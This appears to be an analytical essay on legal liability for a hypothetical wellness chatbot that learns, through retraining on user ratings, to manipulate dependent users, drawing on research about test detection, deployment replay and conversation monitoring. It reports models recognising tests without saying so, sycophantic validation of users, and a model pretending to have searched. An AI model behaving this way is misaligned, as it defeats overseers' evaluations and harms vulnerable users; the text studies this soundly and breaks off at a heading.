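Some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when they detect a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label its own transcripts as tests or real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

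A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer that only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the model was recognizing tests less often.

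More realistic tests are hard to build. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve sycophancy audits by giving the auditor more lifelike user messages. The full conversations were still just as easy to tell from real ones, apparently because the scenarios were harmful and the exchanges developed unnaturally.

Test awareness gives a developer a further reason to distrust clean results, though the wellness chatbot would pass the standard tests without it.

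Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help to detect both test awareness and manipulation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of six models (the numbers a model computes on the way to a reply). Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but the probe is too unreliable to judge a single conversation. On manipulation, *CoMPASS* cites work by Lu and others in which conversations with emotionally vulnerable users moved a model's activations away from those of its usual assistant character. A company could watch for that shift even when the words look harmless. The shift would only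 be a reason to look closer, since a model can drop its usual character without manipulating anyone.

### Replaying and monitoring real conversations

OpenAI now replays real conversations to try to keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader estimated how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they repeated the measurement on live conversations to check the forecast's accuracy. Because the users are real, a large enough sample includes dependent users and whatever they reveal about themselves.

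OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested whether replaying conversations with a new model could forecast how often it would misbehave after release. The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For categories of forbidden content, the paper also compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7.

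The forecasting method did worse on the category closest to learned manipulation. OpenAI's "emotional reliance" category covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 such replies per 100,000, slightly below the 12.6 measured for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 32.1. A company relying on the forecast would have expected a small improvement when the rate was about to rise to two and a half times its previous level. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, and they expect to reduce those differences.

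The wellness chatbot's behaviour occurs in 0.6% of conversations, which is far more common than this. The deployer could replay a few thousand of the previous week's conversations before releasing each new version, and a reasonably accurate grader would find the problem. The developer has no access to those conversations. It could use public chat collections instead, but when Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did so, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

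After release, a company can also examine real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. This is broader than manipulation because it includes users who willingly hand over decisions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

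Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was far more common in some areas, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health and wellness. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the model usually validated what the user already thought and rarely fabricated information. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential was more common when the vulnerability was more severe.

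Sharma and colleagues checked both models against human judgement. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and missed the rest. The larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. They advise against treating the rates as precise.

Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgements, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings and stands in for them during training. When it chose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. So training with a standard preference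 model may not correct the problem.

Monitoring of this kind treats each conversation separately. It would record that the chatbot encouraged A to stop taking the tablets, but not that A ended up in hospital, unless A returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. It also may not reveal the cause of a trend. For example, disempowerment potential rose during 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the cause was new models, different users or more candid users.

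### Tendency, strategy and victim

A 2024 experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training a chatbot on user approval can teach it to exploit vulnerable users, and OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Anyone who licensed or retrained a chatbot after that could have known of the general risk before release, without running any tests.

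Finding the specific strategy takes work. Before it licensed the model, the developer could have found the occasional encouraging replies with about 300 conversations in which testers played dependent users asking about their tablets. It could not have tested how the deployer's retraining would later change those replies. Once the behaviour was established, the deployer could have found it in any week with nine such conversations or a few hundred random transcripts, provided its grader recognised the harm. The deployer would have had to think of testing with dependent users, but not necessarily of medication, because an open-ended audit can turn up behaviour that nobody listed in advance. For example, OpenAI's replay method would have turned up "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The sales pitch that cost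 B $3,000 is a separate strategy, and a grader might take it for ordinary advertising.

Nobody could have identified the specific victims before release. Transcripts contain signs of dependence and vulnerability, so after release the deployer might have used ratings like those of Sharma and colleagues to identify A as at risk while A was still taking the tablets. It could not have used them to predict whether A would follow the advice. D appears in no transcript. About D, the deployer could have known at most that some of its users drive and that stopping certain medicines makes driving dangerous.

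## Harm that passes through the victim's own decision

Manipulation injures people by changing what they choose, so a human decision usually comes between the system and the injury. In the wellness chatbot example, A decided to stop taking the tablets and later to drive, and B decided to pay for the coaching plan. Such decisions make it harder for claimants to prove causation, which they must do even under strict liability.

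Factual causation fails if A would have stopped that week anyway because of the side effects. If A can rule that out, the company will contest legal causation by arguing that A is an adult who heard bad advice and freely chose to follow it.

### When a choice breaks the chain

Lawyers call the victim's decision an intervening act, which can break the chain of causation. Much of the law on self-inflicted harm comes from cases about suicide. American courts traditionally held that a suicide breaks the chain as a matter of law, which lets a judge dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Toomey (2024), in *The Causes of Minor Suicide*, links this "suicide rule" to a time when suicide was a crime. He cites an 1881 case in which the court held that a suicide was not a foreseeable result of the person's earlier injuries.

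The rule has exceptions, which the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld summarised in a 2019 review for Jotwell. A claim can proceed if the defendant's negligence caused insanity, delirium or an irresistible impulse. It can also proceed if the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatrist may, or (in most courts) if an intentional wrong was a substantial factor in the death. None of these exceptions fits learned manipulation well. A dependent user who believes a flattering reply is usually not delirious. The chatbot's deployer offers something like therapy but has not taken the user on as a patient. The exception for intentional wrongs would suit a human manipulator, but nobody intended the chatbot to learn manipulation.

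Courts are slowly moving away from the suicide rule. *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) found that it was still the norm in negligence cases, with a slight trend towards ordinary principles of causation. HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?* reports that South Carolina's Supreme Court has denied that the state has any such general rule. In *Bourne v. Valdes* (full text on FindLaw), Nevada's Supreme Court refused in June 2025 to adopt the rule for medical malpractice. A doctor had taken a patient off an anti-anxiety drug, allegedly without tapering the dose, and the patient killed himself about six months later. The majority held that the suicide would break the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. The dissent considered the link too remote after six months and many other events.

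A's case should be easier than these. A meant to stop taking the tablets but did not mean to end up in hospital. A court that lets a jury consider liability for a suicide can hardly refuse to let it consider liability for a misguided decision about medication.

### Whether a manipulated choice is free

The leading English case, *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008), suggests an argument for claimants. A man suffered a severe head injury through his employer's negligence, became depressed and killed himself. The House of Lords held the employer liable for the death. Lord Bingham said the suicide was "not a voluntary, informed decision", because the depression had impaired the man's judgement. According to i-law's summary of the case, a free choice normally breaks the chain of causation because it would be unfair to make a defendant pay for an independent decision for which it was not responsible.

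A manipulated choice is arguably not informed if the chatbot misled the user, and not fully voluntary if it exploited a weakness. But in *Corr* the employer's negligence had caused the depression, whereas if A was lonely and dependent before opening the app, the chatbot exploited a weakness the deployer did not create.

Another argument works even if A's choice was free. The Independent's *Wednesday Law Report* (1999) describes *Reeves*, in which a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in custody. The police could not rely on his act as breaking the chain of causation, because they had a duty to guard against that act. Similarly, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, as Toomey explains. If retraining a chatbot on raw approval ratings is careless,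 that is largely because the chatbot may learn to talk users into bad decisions. It would be strange if such a decision then excused the company.

I think this is a stronger argument than the one from *Corr*, because A doesn't have to prove any impairment.

It does require A to prove that the company should have expected such decisions, and the police in *Reeves* had far more control over their prisoner than a deployer has over its users.

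According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. They can still argue about the user's decision.

### People who were looking for agreement

The defence's best reply is that the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. Someone who has half decided to stop taking tablets may ask a chatbot, a forum and a friend until one of them agrees. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the model mostly validated what users already thought. Many of the people harmed were also ill beforehand. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, defending a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, relied on the boy's account of suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT.

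This is a strong reply, and it shows a gap in Yao's proposal. Yao would free users from responsibility when a system drifts away from anything they asked for. But a chatbot trained on approval drifts towards what the user wants to hear, so the conversation log may look like cooperation between them.

But people who look for agreement are often undecided. Toomey describes the Massachusetts prosecution of Michelle Carter, whose boyfriend had abandoned a suicide attempt and was having second thoughts when she urged him by text message to go through with it. The state's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter. It reasoned that he would have caused his own death if he had completed the attempt without stopping, but that she encouraged him after he stopped. Carter knew what she was encouraging, so the case is little help in judging a company's fault, but it does show that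 an existing wish to do something needn't rule out a later influence as a cause.

A victim's prior illness makes it harder to prove that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot, but easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

### Proving what caused the decision

Chat logs can show who first mentioned stopping the tablets, whether A hesitated, and how often the chatbot returned to the subject. A message from A saying "I wouldn't have dared without you" would be strong evidence. Yao treats the log as the main evidence and proposes that courts draw an adverse inference against the company that controlled the logging if it can't produce the log.

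An expert could also compare versions of the model, much as OpenAI replays conversations before a release. The current version and the one from before the retraining would each write the crucial reply 100 times. If the old version encouraged A once and the current version 50 times, the retraining almost certainly explains the reply. If both did so equally often, the fault probably lies in the developer's original model. The comparison only works if the deployer kept its old versions, and it can't show what A would have done after a better reply.

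Group statistics can help with that. Suppose that hospital admissions after stopping medication rise from 2 to 3 per 10,000 users when a new version comes out, and nothing else changes. Of every three cases, two would have happened anyway. The chance that the new version caused any particular case is

(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3

Epidemiologists call this share the attributable risk. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, covers this measure. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", so one third isn't enough. On statistics alone, the rate would have to more than double.

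However, the answer depends heavily on the group. Among the wellness chatbot's million users, the same increase means 300 admissions instead of 200. If the chatbot encourages only the 20,000 dependent users, all 100 extra admissions come from that group.

| Group | Cases expected without the new version | Cases with it | Chance that it caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 200 | 300 | 33% |
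| Dependent users, if their usual risk is average | 4 | 104 | 96% |
| Dependent users, if their usual risk is ten times the average | 40 | 140 | 71% |

A would therefore lose using the figures for all users, but would probably win using the figures for dependent users. The deployer is most likely to have the data needed to identify dependent users, though it would seldom know who went to hospital.

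The calculation also assumes that the new version prevented no admissions. If the new version kept one person per 10,000 out of hospital and put two others in, the rate would still rise from 2 to 3, but the new version would have caused two of the three admissions.

If courts used only the figures for all users, none of the 300 patients would win, even though the deployer injured 100 of them. How bad that is depends on the purpose of tort law. Robertson (2009) contrasts economic theories, which can largely do without causation, with theories of corrective justice, for which it is the "linchpin". Letting the deployer off weakens its incentive to be careful, but making it compensate all 300 would pay 200 people it never harmed.

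According to Geistfeld, American courts require less certainty about the extent of the damage once a claimant has proved that the defendant caused some compensable injury. If A can prove that the chatbot caused withdrawal symptoms, A may need less evidence to recover for the complications that followed.

### Sharing the blame and accepting the risk

Under comparative fault, which English lawyers call contributory negligence, a court reduces the damages by the claimant's share of the responsibility. In *Reeves* the reduction was 50%. Clyde & Co's *Can there be contributory negligence in suicide cases?* (2019) describes a later case in which the judge rejected a patient's claim against his doctor but said the reduction would otherwise have been 25%. Lord Neuberger had proposed a spectrum in *Corr* based on how far an impairment attributable to the defendant had overborne the person's autonomy,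 and the judge placed the patient in the middle of it. On that approach, the more completely the chatbot manipulated A, the less the court would reduce A's damages.

This reduction also applies under strict liability. Section 25 of the Restatement, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, applies it to claims over animals and abnormally dangerous activities.

Acceptance of risk can defeat a claim altogether, but normally only if the claimant knew of the risk and took it voluntarily. That is hard to prove against someone whom a chatbot has covertly manipulated. The defence failed in *Corr* because the man's actions were not sufficiently voluntary, as Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13* notes.

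### The benefit exclusion

Section 24 of the Restatement is a more serious obstacle for users. It denies strict liability claims to people who approach a dangerous animal or activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit from that contact or that proximity". *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes the examples from the 2005 draft. A neighbour injured by an escaped zoo animal has a strict liability claim, but an injured visitor to the zoo does not. The exclusion also covers a vet who treats a dangerous dog and a customer who rides a stable's dangerous horse. The visitor, the vet and the customer can still sue for negligence.

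A, B and C opened the app for advice or company, so they are in much the same position as the zoo visitor. Not knowing about the danger wouldn't help them, because the draft's commentary denies the rider a strict liability claim even where the stable negligently failed to warn of the horse's special danger.

They could appeal to the reason for the rule, which Simons connects to the idea that strict liability is fairest when the defendant benefits from an activity and other people bear the risk. When both sides benefit, negligence is the default. A dependent user whom the chatbot has learned to exploit may get little real benefit, while the deployer gets the ratings and the revenue. But the rule's wording depends on the user's purpose in approaching, and a zoo visitor gets no benefit from being mauled either. Simons also warns that "benefit" can be read too broadly, since everyone arguably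 benefits from blasting if it makes buildings cheaper.

The British rule is more favorable to users. Section 5 of the Animals Act 1971, in the part on *Strict liability for damage done by animals*, excludes liability for damage that is wholly the victim's own fault and for damage to someone who "voluntarily accepted the risk". Seeking a benefit does not by itself count as accepting the risk. It is less clear how specific the victim's knowledge of the risk must be. In a riding case that Mondaq describes, the trial judge found that the claimant had accepted the risk because she knew that horses may buck when startled. By analogy, a deployer might argue that everyone knows chatbots flatter people. A could answer that knowing this is very different from knowing that a wellness app may talk its users out of taking their medication.

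Escaping the exclusion would not help B and C much, because the Restatement's strict liability for animals and dangerous activities covers only physical harm, and they suffered none. C may avoid the problem of the intervening choice, since a chatbot can distress someone without persuading them to do anything.

D never approached the chatbot, accepted no risk and bears no blame unless D was also careless on the road. If courts applied these strict liability rules to chatbots, D might be the only one of the four who could use them. But D has the longest chain of causation to prove, because A first stopped the tablets and then drove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an English criminal case in which the judge found that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason a mentally ill man set out to kill the Queen. The judge did not rule on the chatbot company's liability,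 but the finding shows that a court can trace a threat to a third party back to a chatbot's words. D's claim would then depend largely on what A knew. If A did not know that stopping the tablets made driving dangerous, the decision to drive was not informed, but if A did know, the deployer would argue that D should sue A.

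## Fault-based liability and what a careful developer should have foreseen

Even if A can link the hospital stay to the chatbot, A must still show that one of the companies was careless. The general duty of reasonable care covers A's physical injury, so the dispute will be about breach. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which jurors must decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

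### What testing would have prevented

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about an unattended barge, proposed a way to make that question more precise. Under the Hand formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose it would cost the deployer $200,000 a year to employ testers who play dependent users. Without them, the chatbot causes two injuries a year like A's, at $1 million each. With them, the deployer would notice the problem in time to prevent 60% of these injuries. On average, testing would save

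2 × $1 million × 60% = $1.2 million

a year, six times what it costs, so it was careless to skip it. It would still be careless at any catch rate above 10%, the point where the saving equals the cost. And $200,000 is a generous budget, given that nine conversations with a dependent persona can reveal the behaviour once it is established.

But this calculation relies on hindsight. When the deployer decided how much to test, nobody knew that the chatbot would injure anyone, and courts judge that decision by what a reasonable company would have expected at the time. Foreseeability therefore enters the formula as the probability that such a company would have given to the retraining turning out this way. If that probability was only 10%, the expected saving falls to $120,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of testing. Testing is worth its cost only if the probability is above about 17%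 ($200,000 / $1.2 million).

The estimate also depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. A company might reasonably have put the chance of the medication advice at only 2%, but the same testers would notice a chatbot that encouraged gambling, crash diets or breaking off contact with one's family. If there are twenty such possibilities, each as likely and as costly as the medication advice, the expected saving is 20 × 2% × $1.2 million = $480,000. In deciding breach, a court should count every harm the precaution would have prevented, which favours a fairly broad description of the risk.

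A must also prove that the missing tests made a difference. With a catch rate of 60%, testing would probably have prevented A's injury. With a catch rate of 40%, A would probably have been injured anyway, even though the deployer would still be careless for skipping tests that would save four times their cost. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers, because the models are too opaque for anyone to trace an injury back to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole category of deserving claimants. If a manufacturer leaves out a warning, for example, many courts presume that the user would have followed it. By analogy, a court could presume that the deployer would have acted on a bad test result. A would still need an expert to run the test on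 the old versions of the model to show that it would have produced a bad result.

The expert would not have to explain how the network works. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge car makers on their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and employers on how they train and supervise staff, without needing to understand how anyone's brain works.

### Whether the retraining was careless

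If testing would have caught nothing, perhaps because no grader could tell the harmful replies from kind ones, its expected saving is zero and the deployer did nothing wrong by not testing. But the deployer could have stopped retraining the chatbot on raw ratings. If the retraining caused both injuries, stopping it would have saved $2 million a year, or $2 for each of the million users. Under the Hand formula, the retraining was careless if it was worth less than $2 million a year to the deployer and its users together.

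This could be hard to decide, because ratings help a company learn which answers people find useful. A's lawyers would therefore look for a cheaper precaution than giving up ratings altogether. For instance, the deployer could have left conversations about medication out of the training data. If that would have cost $300,000 in lost quality and saved $1 million by preventing half the injuries, then leaving those conversations in was careless.

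A deployer that tests well also has a better case for continuing to retrain. If testing prevents 60% of the injuries, the remaining ones cost $800,000 a year, or 80 cents per user.

The developer did not choose the weekly retraining, and Ramakrishnan would not hold it responsible for everything its customers do. In his example, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and the original developer should not pay unless it had some reason to suspect the carelessness. In the wellness chatbot case, the developer may have had such a reason if it knew that the deployer planned to train on approval ratings. A warning in the licence documents would have cost almost nothing, so even a small chance of preventing an injury would justify it.

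### Foreseeing the kind of failure or the particular trick

These calculations depend on how the risk looked beforehand, and legal scholars disagree about how much a company could have known. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) divides the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system has goals other than those people gave it. Lior considers harm from malfunctions generally foreseeable and sees little difficulty with misuse. Alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, because experts constantly warn about them, but it is extremely difficult to predict which one will occur.

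Lior would have courts describe the risk in general terms. Companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway, so it seems fair to hold them to that knowledge. Lior also argues that a narrower test would defeat deterrence, since companies could always use the alignment problem to escape liability. This second argument is weaker, because liability can make a company more careful only if it could have taken further precautions, and a general awareness of alignment failures isn't enough to identify them. One of Lior's examples is a hypothetical AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and mines the whole earth for material. A description of the risk broad enough to cover both this and A's tablets won't help a deployer decide what to test.

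Claimants don't need such a broad description for learned manipulation. The wellness chatbot pursued high ratings, as the deployer had trained it to, rather than a goal of its own. The deployer could have asked which users might give a thumbs-up to bad advice.

Other scholars doubt that foreseeability can work for AI at all. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, write that AI's autonomy protects users, deployers and developers from liability, because it obscures the foresight and intent on which legal doctrines depend. They cite Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that the maker of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will later do. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expected injured people to lose regularly under existing negligence law.

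In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a harmless instruction and had no part in training the agent, whereas the deployer of the wellness chatbot retrained it every week on ratings, a signal known to be gameable. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine a system's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of the human choices behind them. In the wellness chatbot case, that evidence would point to the deployer's choice to train on the ratings.

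Matthias's point defeats a claim only if the claimant must show that someone could have predicted the particular trick, and negligence law generally requires less. The defence is more convincing when a company has searched for the whole class of failures and missed one that careful people would also have missed. For example, a chatbot might learn to give advice that sounds sensible but does damage only after months. A deployer that had tested the chatbot with dependent users and read the suspicious transcripts could then argue that it foresaw the danger and did what it could.

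A deployer that did not look for harmful behaviour is in a weaker position than one that did. Rane (2026) observes that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could foresee it with enough time and resources currently have the least incentive to do so. If that is right, courts should judge foresight by what a reasonable investigation would have revealed, not by what occurred to the company's staff.

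### Behaviour that science cannot predict

The hardest case for negligence is a harm that no known precaution would have prevented. In the 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on harms from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In Weil's view, a court applying negligence looks for a further safety measure that the defendant should have taken. It does not ask whether a defendant who acted carefully should have engaged in the activity at all. If no measure would have prevented the harm, the victim loses. Weil concludes that strict liability should apply.

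Economists call this the difference between the level of care and the level of activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer road to the shops because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, and the view may not be worth that risk. But hardly any court would find the driver negligent for choosing that road if he drove carefully.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong to apply this to AI. Releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can count as too much activity, but it is at least as natural to call it a lack of care in developing and releasing models. Even if the problem is too much activity, courts can find it negligent to do something that nobody can do with acceptable safety. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or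 should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid in the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), who said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims, partly out of deference to social norms. These norms allow people to drive for pleasure, but he argues that they do not excuse releasing a system that may do something dangerous merely because the danger is hard to predict. A company that told a jury it had been unable to reduce the risk and had gone ahead anyway would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case of an AI developer arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it defended the lawsuit over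 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicide.

Ramakrishnan is right that a developer can be negligent in deciding to release a product, but his authorities also show how demanding the test is. The claim in *Lance* required a drug too harmful for anyone to use, whereas the wellness chatbot gives 98% of its users proper advice. The claimant in *Bolton v Stone*, who was hit by a cricket ball in the road outside the ground, lost because the risk was so small. Weil is therefore right that if a product is very useful and its remaining risk is small and unavoidable, releasing it is reasonable, and the few people it injures get no compensation under negligence.

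The wellness chatbot does not fit Weil's description, though. Researchers had already demonstrated this kind of behaviour, a few test conversations would have revealed it, and the deployer could have prevented it by changing the training data. Even if testing had been useless, A could argue that nobody should retrain a wellness chatbot weekly on raw ratings, without having to argue that nobody should offer one. A court could easily treat that narrower argument as a question of care.

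### Losses that no duty covers

B and C face an obstacle even if the deployer should have foreseen the harm. Negligence law imposes a duty to protect other people's bodies and property, but it imposes a duty to protect their money or feelings only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole".

He explains the rule on financial loss by imagining a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about share prices, and a passer-by relies on them and loses her savings. She has no claim, even if the trader should have foreseen this. Courts have long treated careless accountants similarly. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm negligently approved a client's books, and a lender who relied on its report could not recover the money. The rule has exceptions for people who have a contract or some other special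 relationship with the defendant. B might fit one of them when suing the deployer, which invited B to rely on its app's advice, but is unlikely to fit one when suing the developer.

The exceptions for emotional harm are just as narrow. They cover people who see a close relative killed, people who were in physical danger themselves, and a few relationships, such as an undertaker's with a bereaved family. Courts have rarely added a seller's relationship with a customer. C fits none of these exceptions.

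The gap also affects how much care a company has reason to take. If 3% of the 20,000 dependent users bought the $3,000 coaching plan, they lost $1.8 million in total, nearly as much as the two injuries cost. Yet the deployer's lawyers could leave most of this sum out of the Hand formula by arguing that the company owed those users no duty to protect their money.

A general duty to avoid such losses would go too far. Ramakrishnan worries that a general duty to avoid distress could make companies liable for retiring a model, since some users grieved as if they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. He would instead base new duties on intentional torts and criminal law. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to release a system whose conduct would be a tort or crime, such as fraud, if a comparable human engaged in it. He is open to similar but narrower duties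 for other companies in the supply chain. The deployer, which produced the harmful tendency by retraining the model, is an obvious candidate.

B would have to prove that a human salesperson who knowingly said the same things would have committed fraud, and that the company took too little care to stop its chatbot from saying them. This avoids the question of whose intention counts, because B would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a chatbot can have intentions.

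To support the new duty, Ramakrishnan points to developers' promises to governments that they would guard against such behaviour, and to courts' greater willingness to protect people who depend heavily on others. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely economic, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. The case helps claimants who can point to earlier warning signs about the same chatbot, but is weaker support for a duty based on what chatbots in general may do.

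The proposal would help B only if the sales pitch resembled fraud. If the chatbot falsely said that the coaching plan had cured people with B's condition, B would have a good case. If it said nothing false but made B feel that refusing would end their friendship, that would be manipulation but not deceit. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could also draw on the law of fiduciaries, who must put another person's interests before their own, or on users' clear expectations about safety. Either might cover a wellness app that uses a lonely person's attachment to sell things. But he is unsure whether the duty should protect people whose reliance was unreasonable, and a defendant would surely argue that it was unreasonable to spend $3,000 because a chatbot recommended it.

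C would have to argue by analogy with intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. A chatbot that told C every night that nobody else could ever love C might meet that standard, but one that only flattered C until C felt foolish would not. C has no diagnosed illness, so severe distress would also be hard to prove, and C would probably still lose.

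### Treating the behaviour as evidence of carelessness

Under fault-based liability, a victim's main difficulty is the cost of proving breach. The company has the training records and most of the relevant knowledge. Independent experts may be reluctant to testify, because many used to work for the large AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan expects victims of very bad behaviour to find enough evidence eventually, but the expense lowers their likely settlements and may stop some from suing.

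He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. Courts already allow this under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

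It is hard to say what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan considers three tests: whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violates a clear expectation of safety, and whether it goes against the developer's specific intentions. The first may not help A, because encouraging someone to give up their tablets isn't obviously a crime or a tort. The second should, because people expect a wellness app not to talk them out of prescribed treatment. A log in which the chatbot repeatedly does so would probably be enough. If the log contains only remarks like "you know your body best", it is less clear that anything malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan would require proof of fault before holding a company liable for a medical chatbot's plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

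For B, a false sales pitch might pass the first test, but one that looks like ordinary advertising would not easily pass any of them. The inference relieves a claimant of having to produce further evidence of breach, but C's claim fails before that point unless a court recognises a duty.

How much a jury should infer from a malfunction depends on how well precautions work. Suppose half of all deployers test with dependent personas and half do not, and testing prevents 60% of injuries. For every 100 people whom the careless companies injure, the careful ones injure 40. Without other evidence, the chance that a given victim was injured by a careless company is

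100 / (100 + 40) = 71%

If testing prevented nothing, this figure would fall to 50%, and the jury would learn nothing from the injury about whether the company had been careful. The result also depends on how common carelessness is. If nine companies in ten test, and testing still prevents 60% of injuries, only 22% of the victims were injured by a careless company. So the malfunction inference is strongest where effective precautions exist and many companies neglect them. It offers little help to people injured by the unpredictable and unpreventable behaviour that Weil has in mind, unless the jury is willing to find that releasing the system was itself careless.

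Ramakrishnan proposes changes to the law. Legislators have already adopted two measures that bear on fault, one in California and one in the European Union.

### California's AB 316

AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It applies to both companies in the wellness chatbot case. When the governor signed the bill, its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, said in a statement that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm and suicide.

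The rule still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A deployer therefore can't argue that it isn't responsible because the chatbot acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful company would have expected a chatbot to learn this behavior. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments.

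AB 316 still prevents the deployer from presenting the chatbot as an independent actor whose decision breaks the chain of causation, as a human's decision sometimes does. The deployer can blame the developer, or A, but presumably not the chatbot, which is neither a person nor an entity in law. Evidence that the chatbot was unpredictable is relevant only to whether the deployer took reasonable care, and it may hurt the deployer's case more than it helps, because a less predictable system needs closer monitoring.

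A plaintiff would still have to prove negligence in the ordinary way, and AB 316 leaves judges and juries to decide how specifically a company must have foreseen the harm.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

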